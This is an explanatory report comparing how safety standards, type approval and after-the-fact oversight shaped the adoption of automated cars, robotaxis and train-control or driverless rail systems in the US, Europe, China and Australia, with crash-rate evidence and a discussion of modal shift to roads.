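ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers malfunctions, such as an electrical fault or a programming error. The manufacturer lists how each function could fail, then rates each failure by how badly it could injure someone, how often the car is in a situation where the failure could cause an accident, and how easily the driver could prevent it. The combined rating determines how strictly engineers must write and test the software. For the most dangerous failures, they have to link every requirement to the code that implements it and to a test of that code.

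This suits ordinary software, but no engineer wrote the rule a neural network uses to recognise a pedestrian, so there is no line of code to link to. The rating also depends on the driver. If a supervising person could easily brake, the failure counts as more controllable and the software may need less rigorous development. Keeping the driver in charge can therefore save a carmaker engineering work too.

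The 2022 standard ISO 21448 covers accidents in which nothing broke. For example, a camera may work properly while the software mistakes a white lorry for bright sky. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger such errors, test the car in them, search for conditions it had not anticipated, and consider foreseeable misuse by drivers.

UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, mainly covers vehicles without a human driver. It requires a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe for its intended use. The company must also keep collecting data that could prove the argument wrong.

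None of these standards sets a maximum crash rate, and US federal law does not require carmakers to follow them.

### Permission before sale or recall afterwards

In the EU, a national authority must examine and approve each type of vehicle or component before it goes on the road, a process called type approval. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, contrasts this with the United States, where manufacturers certify their own cars and the regulator checks them once they are in use. That regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), can investigate defects and press for a recall. No US federal standard specifies how well automated driving software must drive.

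However, American states decide who may drive on their roads, so a car that takes over from its driver is subject to state law. WardsAuto describes certifying a Level 3 system in the US as a complex, state-by-state challenge. A Level 2 system mostly avoids this because the human is still legally the driver.

European approvals for automated driving mostly follow regulations agreed at a United Nations forum. UN Regulation 157, adopted in 2020, covers Level 3 systems on motorways. Its speed limit was initially 60 km/h, and a later amendment raised it to 130 km/h. When the car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it begins to stop by itself. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in 2024, covers Level 2 systems and requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention.

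So Europe has a gate at both levels. The US has no federal gate at either, but some states have one at Level 3.

### Mercedes and Tesla

Mercedes-Benz waited for certification before releasing its Drive Pilot system. Germany approved it at the end of 2021, and it reached Nevada and California in 2023, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). The article calls it the world's first Level 3 system in a production car to win legal approval, although Honda had already leased about 100 Level 3 cars in Japan. While Drive Pilot was on, the driver could watch videos or play games, and Mercedes took responsibility for accidents.

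Drivers could rarely use Drive Pilot because it worked only in congested motorway traffic, in daylight and good weather, on roads with a high-precision map. German buyers paid €5,000 to €9,000 for it, and Americans paid $2,500 a year.

Tesla sold a system that left the driver responsible. In 2015 it introduced Autopilot, a Level 2 system used mainly on motorways. In late 2022 it let every North American customer who had paid for "Full Self-Driving", which was also Level 2 despite its name, use a test version on city streets. In February 2023 Tesla recalled that software in about 363,000 cars over its behaviour at junctions. According to Dnistran in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, Drive Pilot did not reach American drivers until late 2023, and then only as an option on two luxury sedans.

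| | Mercedes Drive Pilot | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE level | 3 | 2 |
| Permission in the US | State by state | None before sale |
| First approval in Europe | Germany, end of 2021 | Netherlands, April 2026 |
| Where it works | Mapped motorways, in traffic jams, by day, in good weather | Motorways and city streets |
| Responsible while it is on | Mercedes | The driver |
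| Status in late 2026 | Dropped from the new S-Class and EQS | On sale in the US and in some EU countries |

Carscoops reports that Drive Pilot's top speed was 60 km/h in the United States and, after an upgrade, 95 km/h in Germany.

Mercedes no longer offers Drive Pilot in its new cars. Neither the S-Class it launched in January 2026 nor the revised EQS has it. The replacement, MB.Drive Assist Pro, is a Level 2 system that changes lanes, handles junctions and responds to traffic lights, while the driver watches the road and stays responsible. Mercedes launched it in China first. Bierenkoven expects selected owners in California to get an early version in December 2026, with a wider US release in spring 2027 (*I Tried Mercedes' New Hands-Free Driving Tech. It Nearly Drove Me Everywhere*).

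When Mercedes dropped Drive Pilot, it told WardsAuto that it was working on a Level 3 system for speeds of up to 81 miles an hour (130 km/h). By November, its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying the company would skip Level 3 and go straight to Level 4, which he does not expect in production cars until after 2030.

### Why carmakers sell the level below

This is displacement between product categories. In America, certification is required for Level 3, so a carmaker can keep making a Level 2 system more capable without ever needing it. The S-Class shows the shift within a single model, since buyers who would have ordered the certified system can now order only the supervised one. The displacement share among those buyers is probably close to 100 percent.

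But certification is only part of the explanation, because Mercedes already had its certificates. It gave up Drive Pilot partly because customers rarely used it. Burzer said that being first with a technology doesn't mean meeting customers' actual needs. Mercedes also told WardsAuto that a Level 3 car needs fully redundant steering, braking and power, so that it can keep driving safely if one of them fails while nobody is watching. A Level 2 car can rely on its driver to take over. Even without any approval process, Level 3 would cost more to build, and the manufacturer would pay for its crashes.

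Regulation 157 may have hurt adoption of certified automation by initially capping speed at 60 km/h, which limited its use to traffic jams. But the UN later raised the cap to 130 km/h, and Mercedes only reached 95 km/h.

Whether this kind of displacement hurts anyone depends on how dangerous supervised systems are. IIHS points out that supervising a machine is monotonous, which can make drivers less attentive, and that many drivers trust the technology too much. A better Level 2 system may make both problems worse, because a driver who hasn't had to intervene for a month has little reason to expect trouble. But it can also help on journeys where Drive Pilot would have stayed off.

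### Crash reports without mileage

Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has required companies to report crashes involving automation above Level 1. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) explain in *Rise of the machines* that the reports are hard to use because companies do not have to report how far their vehicles drive. The reports alone therefore don't show whether a hundred crashes happened over a million miles, which would be alarming, or over a billion, which would be excellent.

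In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States, because NHTSA thought Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was a software update with more warnings. NHTSA had reviewed 956 crashes and concluded that foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part in at least 13 fatal ones. In April 2024, it opened a new inquiry into whether the update was enough.

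Those figures can't show whether Autopilot is more or less dangerous than ordinary driving. That would require knowing how far people drove using the system, on which roads, and how often people crash on those roads without it. Tesla's cars also send crash data to the company automatically, which many rivals' cars don't, so Tesla's list may be longer partly because its reporting is more complete.

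In the break-even calculation, this missing figure is l, the risk when a less cautious actor uses the technology. Under the American approach, regulators found the weakness in Autopilot, but only eight years after launch. An authority that tested driver monitoring before sale might have found it sooner, although European authorities had approved Autopilot, with tighter limits on its steering.

### Waymo's crash record

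The evidence on robotaxis is much better, largely because Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project, publishes the distance its cars drive with no human driver. Its competitors publish little or no such data.

Teoh and his colleagues at IIHS used these mileage figures to compare Waymo with human drivers in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between 2021 and 2024. The raw crash counts were not comparable, because companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while people often don't report real crashes to the police. The researchers started with 1,692 federal records for all companies and removed duplicates and irrelevant incidents, which left 736 crashes. After reading the description of each crash, they judged that a reasonable person would have reported 22 percent of them to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no famous name.

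Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. Smart Cities Dive gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, which makes Waymo's rate 68 percent lower. Deciding what a reasonable person would report is subjective, but human drivers would have had about 200 crashes over the same distance, so the researchers would have had to misjudge well over a hundred incidents to eliminate the difference.

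Waymo's rate was 76 percent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, though that figure is based on few miles.

Waymo has its own comparison, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles through June 2026:

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 percent lower |
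| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 percent lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 percent lower |

Waymo's figures about its own cars deserve some suspicion, but IIHS used its own method and found 81 percent fewer injury crashes. The estimate has also changed little as Waymo has driven more miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier study of 7.1 million Waymo miles that found an 80 percent lower rate of injury crashes. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo also had 92 percent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury than the general driving population, and 90 percent fewer than drivers of the newest cars, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

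The numbers for single cities are less reliable. Waymo reports 90 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, but its own rate there, 0.67 per million miles, is the same as its overall average. The reduction is so large because the human rate used for comparison is 6.71, more than three times the one for Phoenix. Waymo calculates the human rate by giving more weight to the dense streets where its cars mostly drive, which is a sensible correction but can change the result a lot.

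Nearly half of Waymo's remaining injury crashes are rear-end collisions. IIHS found that Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91 percent less often than human drivers do, so in most of these crashes another vehicle probably hit the Waymo.

There is still little evidence on deaths. The serious-injury figures imply that Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. But the US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would have had only about three deaths over Waymo's whole distance. The evidence is also limited because Waymo's cars have driven only on urban roads it mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The human comparison excludes motorways, and none of the cities gets much snow.

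Within those limits, Waymo has gone far beyond the 10 percent improvement that the RAND simulation assumed for the first self-driving cars.

### Is Waymo a less cautious actor?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, long before an international regulation existed for such vehicles. The ISO 26262 standard was already nine years old and UL 4600 had appeared a few months earlier, but no authority had certified a robotaxi against either.

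Waymo does well by the definition of caution used here. It worked on the technology for 11 years before offering public rides without a driver. It uses a safety case and has it analysed independently. It reports its crashes, as the law requires, and voluntarily reports its mileage. It also bears many of the consequences of its mistakes, because it runs the cars itself and has no driver to blame. The main weakness is that Waymo decides when its software is safe enough to release, and outsiders see mostly what happens afterwards.

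Waymo therefore shows that early adopters can be careful. If caution in other places did send passengers to Waymo, the injury figures suggest they would be safer than with a human driver, so the displacement would reduce harm.

Uber's history is closer to what critics of waiting fear. In December 2016, California cancelled the registrations of Uber's self-driving test cars because the company refused to apply for a testing permit. Uber moved the cars to Arizona, which did not require one. In March 2018, one of them struck and killed a pedestrian there while its test driver was looking away from the road. California's rule had moved testing to a state with fewer checks. But the rule was hardly a burden, since about 20 other companies had obtained the permit, and Uber was already a less cautious company before it left.

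Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had permits in California when one of its cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023. A human driver hit the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car, which ran into her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended the permits three weeks later and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. Cruise paid a federal penalty for leaving the dragging out of its first crash reports. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

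Cruise and Waymo operated in the same city under the same rules, so the permits didn't distinguish the careful company from the careless one. Monitoring revealed the difference only after an injury. IIHS could not calculate Cruise's crash rate even in hindsight, because Cruise did not publish comparable mileage.

Kalra, who co-wrote the RAND study, had worried that a bad crash would set back the whole industry. Teoh and colleagues say that the Uber and Cruise crashes reduced public confidence and shut down those companies' programmes. But Waymo's driverless mileage in San Francisco rose from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024, so the collapse of Cruise may have helped a more careful competitor grow.

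### China before and after the Xiaomi crash

China long let carmakers expand driver-supervised automation quickly. Companies added city driving and automatic lane changes through software updates, sometimes in test versions that customers tried on public roads. Their advertising often obscured the difference between driver assistance and self-driving.

On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on an expressway in Anhui province, and three university students died. By Xiaomi's account, the assistance system had been driving at 116 km/h on a stretch narrowed by roadworks. It warned of an obstacle, and the driver took over, but the car crashed within seconds. A Level 3 system under Regulation 157 would have had to give the driver at least ten seconds to take over in an ordinary handover. This requirement did not apply to the supervised system, because its driver was legally expected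 to be watching already.

The Chinese government reacted within weeks. In April 2025, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop using terms that exaggerate what their systems can do and to stop testing unfinished functions on customers. Later that year it published a draft of mandatory safety requirements for Level 2 systems. In December 2025, it gave the first permits for Level 3 cars to one model from Changan and one from Arcfox, a brand of the state-owned carmaker BAIC. The Changan may drive itself only on specified roads in Chongqing at up to 50 km/h, and the Arcfox only on specified roads in Beijing at up to 80 km/h.

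China therefore went in the opposite order from Germany, with supervised systems in wide use years before it opened a narrow approval route for Level 3. That fits the idea that people learn from use, though three people died in the crash that prompted the tighter rules. There is little sign that European caution caused any of these developments. Chinese companies were competing for Chinese customers and would probably have done the same if Germany had approved everything in 2020.

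Mercedes launched its supervised system in China first, which looks more like use moving between countries. But China had already tightened its rules by then, and Mercedes also faced strong local competitors. The company is testing its Level 4 cars on public roads in Abu Dhabi with the Chinese firm Momenta.

### Europe decides on Tesla

European drivers got Tesla's city-driving system about three and a half years after North Americans. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved it on 10 April 2026 after more than 18 months of testing. According to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands* (2026), the approval falls under Regulation 171. The approval also started an EU procedure for new technologies. Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, explains that one country can approve such a technology provisionally, and others may recognise that approval while the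 EU as a whole decides.

According to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, the authority based its decision on more than 1,000 test runs of its own over more than 3,000 hours, and on data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. Researchers had told Reuters that safety statistics Tesla published and gave to RDW amounted to misleading marketing, according to NL Times' *Researchers say Tesla overstated self-driving safety claim in Dutch approval process* (2026). RDW denied that Tesla had misled it and said it had checked the company's data independently.

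When RDW announced the approval, it called the system safer than other driver assistance systems, citing its strict driver monitoring. In its later explanation, RDW made the more modest claim that the system was "at least as safe".

By mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas with the system had driven about 24 million kilometres "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW. RDW didn't define a relevant incident or make clear whether the software was on for the whole distance. Human drivers in Waymo's cities would typically have about three serious crashes over that distance. Dutch roads are generally safer than the roads in those cities, so unassisted drivers might well have had none either.

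Several countries recognised the approval on the grounds that the driver is still responsible. An Estonian official gave this reason in Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026), while admitting that speeding was a concern. The argument is legally sound, but it doesn't make a cyclist safer if the driver has stopped paying attention. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council objected to systems that let drivers take their hands off the wheel and that start manoeuvres by themselves.

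Tesla's European software let drivers set it to exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent. Germany made its support conditional on a new name for the system and a cap of 10 percent, according to 凤凰网's *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026). In November, RDW approved both changes at Tesla's request. The setting now returns to zero whenever the car starts, and the system is called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. These changes came through the approval process. A recall might have produced them too, but probably only after accidents.

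Approval for the whole EU needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65 percent of the population. Nearly a dozen countries, the largest of them Italy, had followed the Dutch by late November, according to The Star's *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026). The committee that might vote postponed its meeting from 1 December to 15 December. If the member states reject the application, the Dutch approval lapses.

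Before April 2026, supporters of the system thought the delay was causing deaths. Alexander Kristensen, a Swedish Tesla owner who campaigned for a trial in Stockholm after the city refused one, told Fortune (2025) that people could die every day that regulators withheld their trust. His claim is about Europeans going without the system, and it holds only if the supervised system is safer than an unassisted driver. Nobody has shown that Europe's delay led more Americans to use the system.

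### The first global rules for driverless cars

On 24 June 2026, the UN vehicle forum adopted the first international regulation for vehicles that drive themselves without supervision, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. It will be UN Regulation 185, for countries that use type approval. The forum adopted a parallel Global Technical Regulation that countries with self-certification can also use. New UN regulations usually take effect about six months or more after adoption, so manufacturers are unlikely to get approvals under this one before 2027.

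The rules set no maximum crash rate. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, the global text took roughly ten years to finalise and relies on a safety case instead of a single performance measure. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists the other requirements, including a system for managing safety within the company, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, and monitoring once the vehicles are in use. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the motoring federation FIA regards the rules as the start of an evolving framework, not as final proof that the technology works.

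By the end of the month the forum adopted these rules, Waymo had driven 271 million miles. The rules call for much of what Waymo was already doing, and early movers may gain further influence. Waymo researchers helped write a checklist for studies that compare robotaxis with human drivers, and the company says the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard. This supports Mussington's warning that those who hold back let others write the standards.

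The new rules apply only to systems that do the whole job of driving, so a manufacturer that can't make a convincing safety case can still sell much the same hardware as a Level 2 system. In Europe that system would have to pass Regulation 171. In the United States it would need no federal approval before sale, and federal records would include its crashes but not its mileage.

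## Railways: slow certification, stalled adoption and traffic on the road

Railways have less room than carmakers to sell technology without certifying it. Software that stops a train at a red signal has to pass an assessment even with a driver in the cab. When certification is slow, travellers can't choose a less tested train, but they and freight customers can use the road, where far more people die per kilometre.

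### What a safety integrity level demands

Railway engineers give each safety function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, based on how rarely it may fail dangerously. Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues (2026), who all work for the train maker Alstom, give the limits as hourly rates in *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. The last column converts them into years of continuous running.

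| Level | Tolerable dangerous failures, per function | One failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours | 11 to 110 years |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours | 110 to 1,100 years |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours | 11,000 to 110,000 years |

On Copenhagen's driverless metro, engineers set SIL 4 for train speed control and for the interlocking, which prevents two trains from getting conflicting routes. They set SIL 3 for the doors.

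AI models typically aim for 80 to 99 percent accuracy, which Lefebvre Renard and colleagues say falls short of these rates. But accuracy can't be compared directly with an hourly failure rate, which also depends on how often a train meets an obstacle. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a train meets a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours and its detector misses one obstacle in 100. The detector then fails dangerously once in 100,000 hours, the highest rate SIL 1 allows. To reach SIL 4, it could miss no more than one obstacle in 100,000. To show that with 95 percent confidence, engineers would need about 300,000 independent encounters with obstacles without a miss. No railway meets that many in normal service, so most would have to be staged or simulated.

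Engineers can use several detectors together so that each one needs to be less reliable. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System for GoA 4 Freight Trains* (2023) proposes this for freight trains that run with no staff on board. In its example, if two detectors fail independently, each can miss about one obstacle in 300 and the pair still reaches SIL 4. But the failures may not be independent, since thick fog may blind a camera and a laser scanner at once.

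### What the software standards say about AI

Software doesn't wear out like a brake, so engineers can't estimate its failure rate from how long similar parts have lasted. European standards therefore tell developers which methods to use at each safety level. For years the main one was EN 50128. CENELEC, the European electrical standards body, approved its successor, EN 50716, in October 2023, and manufacturers could keep using the old one until 30 October 2026, according to CENELEC's *Bahnanwendungen* (2023).

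According to *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020), EN 50128 mentioned AI only briefly, as a way to predict and correct faults and plan maintenance, and only at SIL 0, the least demanding level. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) reported no specific work on certifying AI for railways in France or at the European level.

EN 50716, published as CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2023), grades software techniques, including machine learning, from "mandatory" down to "not recommended". It makes no recommendation for or against machine learning at the lowest level, now called Basic Integrity. At SIL 1 to 4 it grades machine learning "not recommended", as it does software that rearranges itself while running.

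A developer can still use a "not recommended" technique and write down the reasons. If the developer uses an approved combination of techniques, the assessor has to accept the choice and checks only that the developer applied them correctly. The assessor may accept any other combination but does not have to, so a company could spend years on a learned detector and then fail to persuade one assessor. Kilian and colleagues warn of a similar risk under the AI Act.

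CENELEC names four problems that it isn't confident anyone can solve with existing methods or with those now in development:

- The training data may leave out a situation that the train later meets.
- Engineers can't see how the trained software is structured, so they don't know how much of it their tests have covered.
- They can't easily confirm that it has learned the right function, because its main advantage is that it handles cases nobody specified.
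- A small change to an image can completely change what the software takes an object to be.

At SIL 3 and 4, developers must also trace requirements to the finished software, which is as awkward for a neural network as it is under ISO 26262 for cars. A company can trace requirements to the program that trains an obstacle detector and to the computer that runs it, but not to what the detector has learned.

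Lefebvre Renard and colleagues think the only safe way to get a trustworthy explanation today is to use a model that people can read, such as a decision tree. Such models have worked for interlocking, where the rules are logical, but they won't help much with recognising a fallen tree in a camera image.

A new draft amendment, CENELEC's *Railway Applications* (2026), leaves the obstacle detector "not recommended". It adds guidance on AI, including generative AI, but no new technical requirements. According to EVS (2026), the Estonian standards body, the plans include examples of AI where safety isn't at stake and a reminder that the table of grades doesn't strictly apply to support tools. Engineers will also get help with using AI to write or check software.

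The strongest railway evidence for the critics of waiting comes from Lefebvre Renard and colleagues. They say that railways use AI only where safety isn't critical, for example to predict when track equipment will need maintenance, and they blame strict standards and regulations. Alstom has a commercial interest in selling more AI, but the standard supports their claim. CENELEC notes that no generally recognised good practice has emerged yet, and waiting may delay it if it comes mostly from use.

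### Positive train control in the United States

Railways can also be slow to adopt conventional, well-understood technology. Positive train control (PTC) brakes a train automatically before it collides with another, passes a stop signal or takes a curve too fast. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, first recommended it in 1970. In September 2008 a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, ran a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. Congress then required PTC on most main lines by the end of 2015.

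The railways missed the deadline. Congress moved it to the end of 2018 and gave railways that met certain conditions until the end of 2020. According to the NTSB (2021), they met that later deadline. Even then the law didn't cover every passenger, because the federal regulator had exempted some main-line tracks.

Sumwalt (2018), the NTSB's chair, told Congress in September 2018 that PTC could have prevented 22 accidents since the law passed. Those accidents killed 29 people and injured more than 500. In February of that year, he had put the deaths at 23, counting only completed investigations.

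Not all of these deaths resulted from the missed deadline, since the law had allowed seven years. At least eight people died in such crashes after 2015: three in a freight collision in Texas in 2016, three when a passenger train took a curve too fast in Washington state in 2017, and two in South Carolina in 2018. In South Carolina, the signals were out of service because the railway was installing PTC.

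Safety+Health reports that from 1969 to 2019 the NTSB investigated 154 accidents that PTC could have prevented, which killed 305 people and injured 6,883. Roughly nine in ten of those deaths came before Congress required PTC, though the computers and radio links needed for a national system probably didn't exist for part of that time.

Adoption was slow partly because American railways run their locomotives on each other's tracks, so every company's equipment has to work with everyone else's. FreightWaves reports that BNSF, one of the largest freight railways, said it was ready in 2018 but asked for two more years because it couldn't yet interoperate with other railways. A common technical specification mattered, but so did cost, and Congress had set a deadline before the companies had a system that worked across the network.

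While adoption was delayed, the same companies ran the same trains on the same tracks under the old rules, and the work did not shift to less careful operators. Because the new technology was safer than the old from the start and the displacement share was about zero, all of the harm in the break-even calculation came from doing without it.

### The European Train Control System

Europe's version, the European Train Control System (ETCS), began as a way to get trains across borders. It was supposed to replace all of the EU's roughly 30 incompatible national signalling systems, which meant an international locomotive needed several sets of equipment. Equipment on the track or a radio link sends speed limits to the train's computer, which brakes if the driver goes too fast. ETCS is part of a larger package called ERTMS, which also includes a common radio system.

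Its targets have a poor record:

| Target | Planned | In operation |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 plan, by end of 2015 | 10,000 km | About 4,100 km at end of 2016 |
| 2017 plan, by 2023 | 15,703 km | 7,152 km in February 2023 |
| Core network, by end of 2030 | About 62,000 km | 10,600 km at end of 2024 |

The figures for 2009 to 2016 come from the European Court of Auditors, and those for the 2017 plan come from the European Commission's *State of play*. The 2009 plan also called for 25,000 km by the end of 2020. In February 2023 the main corridors had 8,600 km.

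The latest official count is in the work plan that the EU's ERTMS coordinator published in February 2026, the *Third ERTMS Work Plan* (ERA, the EU's railway agency, 2026). By the end of 2024, ETCS covered 12,400 km, or about 10 percent of the whole trans-European network, and 19 percent of the EU's rail vehicles had it. Railway Pro's *ERTMS deployment in EU Member States remains very slow* reports that ETCS covered 17 percent of the core network and that current plans would reach only about half the 2030 target. Speaking for the European railways' association, Mazzola called the 2030 deadline "unachievable" in *ERTMS Status and Outlook* (2026).

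The first technical specifications for ETCS became legally binding in 2002, so a missing standard was not to blame for the slow adoption. The auditors found that many railways were reluctant to invest because the system was expensive and the benefits went mostly to society or to the rail sector as a whole. In Denmark and the Netherlands, equipping the track cost an estimated €1.44 million per kilometre on average. Germany already had two national systems that its track operator thought worked well. Poland had bought trains with ETCS but equipped only 218 km of its 3,763 km of main corridors, so those trains mostly ran with the system switched off.

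Certification added to the delay. The auditors mention lengthy procedures and incompatible versions, and a locomotive owner had to keep paying for upgrades as the specification changed. A later European Commission presentation also lists long, multi-layered approvals, especially for equipment on trains, along with cost, national variants and a shortage of skilled workers. Still, a railway with no business case for ETCS would not have bought it sooner if certification had taken a week.

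Europe's delay probably caused fewer deaths than America's. Many European lines already had national systems that could brake a train automatically, so ETCS often replaced protection that already worked. Its larger benefits were to cross-border traffic, speed and capacity.

Other countries adopted the European signalling system while Europe hesitated. According to the Commission, it is installed or on order for more than 53,000 km of lines outside Europe, most of them new lines, where installation is simpler and faster. These figures don't show that Europe's delay moved use abroad, because a country building a new line needs a signalling system whatever Germany decides. European manufacturers gained customers, but no European owner moved trains to Asia or the Middle East because of the delay.

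### Who runs trains without drivers

Driverless trains are a better test, because some operators have gone much further than others.

| Operator | Approval | What the track is like | Who watches for trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless metros | Safety functions built to SIL 3 and 4 | Closed, often with doors along the platform | Control room |
| Rio Tinto ore trains, Australia | National rail safety regulator, 2018 | Remote desert, 42 public level crossings | Control room, with cameras at crossings |
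| Beijing–Zhangjiakou high-speed line | Chinese rail authorities, 2019 | Fenced, without level crossings | Driver in the cab |
| German regional trains | Research only | Open, with crossings, trees and animals | Driver in the cab |

Metros were the first railways to run trains without drivers, and Europe was an early leader. Lille has had driverless trains since 1983, and Paris opened a driverless line in 1998. Metros could do this under strict rules because they keep people and animals off the track, so the train doesn't need to recognise anything. It needs to know where the other trains are, which conventional software can calculate. Engineers mathematically proved parts of the Paris software correct. Metro operators are as cautious as any on the railway, but they chose an easier problem to automate.

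The mining company Rio Tinto runs 2.4 km long trains between its mines and ports in Western Australia, supervised from Perth, 1,500 km away, according to Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology*. The company announced its automation programme in 2008. According to RailTech's *Rio Tinto gains accreditation for autonomous train operations*, it ran autonomous trains with a driver on board from early 2017 and made its first fully driverless trip, of almost 100 km, that October. Rio Tinto (2018) announced in May 2018 that Australia's rail safety regulator had approved driverless operation, which the company then introduced in phases.

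Rio Tinto's project took a decade of preparation, a supervised trial and a regulator's approval. The company also owns the railway and the ore, so it pays for most accidents itself. The setting made the job manageable. Few people live in the desert, and a loaded ore train takes so long to stop that a camera in the locomotive would often spot an obstacle too late to help anyway.

Rio Tinto's autonomous trains have still had accidents. An empty one derailed in February 2024. Mining Weekly's *Rio Tinto says a driverless iron-ore train derailed in Western Australia* reports that in May another ran into stationary ore wagons, damaging three locomotives and 22 wagons but hurting nobody. The regulator said that a train sent to recover a broken-down ore train had hit it. The regulator's inquiries focused on the signalling systems and whether people had followed them (Mining Magazine's *Autonomous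 train derailment under investigation* (2024)). Rio Tinto suspended a procedure called "on-site override" during the investigation (Trains' *Australian mining railroad reopens after autonomous train collision*). The name suggests that the danger lay in people working around the automation, but that is a guess. Two derailments don't show whether the trains are more dangerous than trains with drivers.

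China fits the idea of a less cautious actor better, at least for the early years of its high-speed network. In July 2011 one high-speed train ran into another near Wenzhou, killing 40 people. Lightning had damaged signalling equipment, which wrongly showed an occupied section of track as clear. The government's investigation blamed serious design flaws in the equipment and the railway ministry, which had let it into service without proper review. China lowered its top train speeds afterwards. Since December 2019, trains on the line from Beijing to Zhangjiakou have driven themselves at up to 350 km/h, with a driver on board to supervise.

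There is no reason to think European caution contributed to the Wenzhou accident. China was building thousands of kilometres of new line for its own passengers and would have needed signalling for them anyway. The accident shows what can happen when an operator skips checks, which is the danger critics of waiting describe, but it isn't a case of waiting shifting adoption to a less cautious operator.

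The German safe.trAIn project aims to produce a safety case for a driverless regional train on open track, a problem the others avoided. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) uses the example of one component, a learned model that marks which parts of a camera image are track. It treats wrongly labelled training images, synthetic images that don't match reality, and poor robustness as especially critical concerns. Each concern becomes a requirement that engineers can check, with evidence that they have met it.

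Another German project, KI-LOK, aims to rely less on the learned part. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control to Validate AI-Based Train Systems*, Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues (2024) analyse the steering system mathematically and add a separate program that checks the AI's perception while the train runs. They tested this in simulation on signal recognition. If the approach works, an assessor could concentrate on the checker, which is conventional software, and worry less about the neural network.

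The operators in the table are ahead of Germany because they run on closed or empty tracks. None of them solved open-track obstacle detection and put it into service before Germany.

Railways might in time follow carmakers in adopting AI as driver assistance. EN 50716 makes no recommendation against AI at Basic Integrity, so a company could perhaps sell an obstacle detector that only alerts the driver, without claiming that it makes the train safe. Drivers might come to depend on it, as some do on supervised driving systems in cars. Meanwhile, American railways have obtained waivers to test automated track inspection, so they are using it before a standard exists but under the regulator's oversight.

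### When travellers take the road instead

The more serious possibility is that slow adoption on the railways leaves people in cars. In a 2013 paper, Ian Savage, an economist at Northwestern University, compared American death rates by mode of transport for 2000 to 2009. Converted to kilometres, his figures are about 4.5 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres in cars and light trucks and about 0.27 on intercity and commuter trains, a ratio of about 17. In the EU both rates are lower, at roughly 2 to 3 for car occupants and 0.1 for train passengers, but the ratio is at least as high.

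These rates cover people inside the vehicle. Trains also kill trespassers and people at level crossings, who make up most railway deaths, but one more passenger on a train that already runs adds almost nothing to those deaths. The car figure includes drunk drivers and teenagers, so a sober, middle-aged commuter on a motorway faces much less risk than the average.

People sometimes leave a safe mode of transport for a dangerous one, and the best-known evidence comes from aviation. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many Americans avoided flying. The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer compared road deaths in the last three months of 2001 with the same months in the previous five years. In a 2004 paper he estimated about 350 extra road deaths, more than the number of people who died aboard the four hijacked planes. In 2006 he extended the comparison to a full year and estimated about 1,500.

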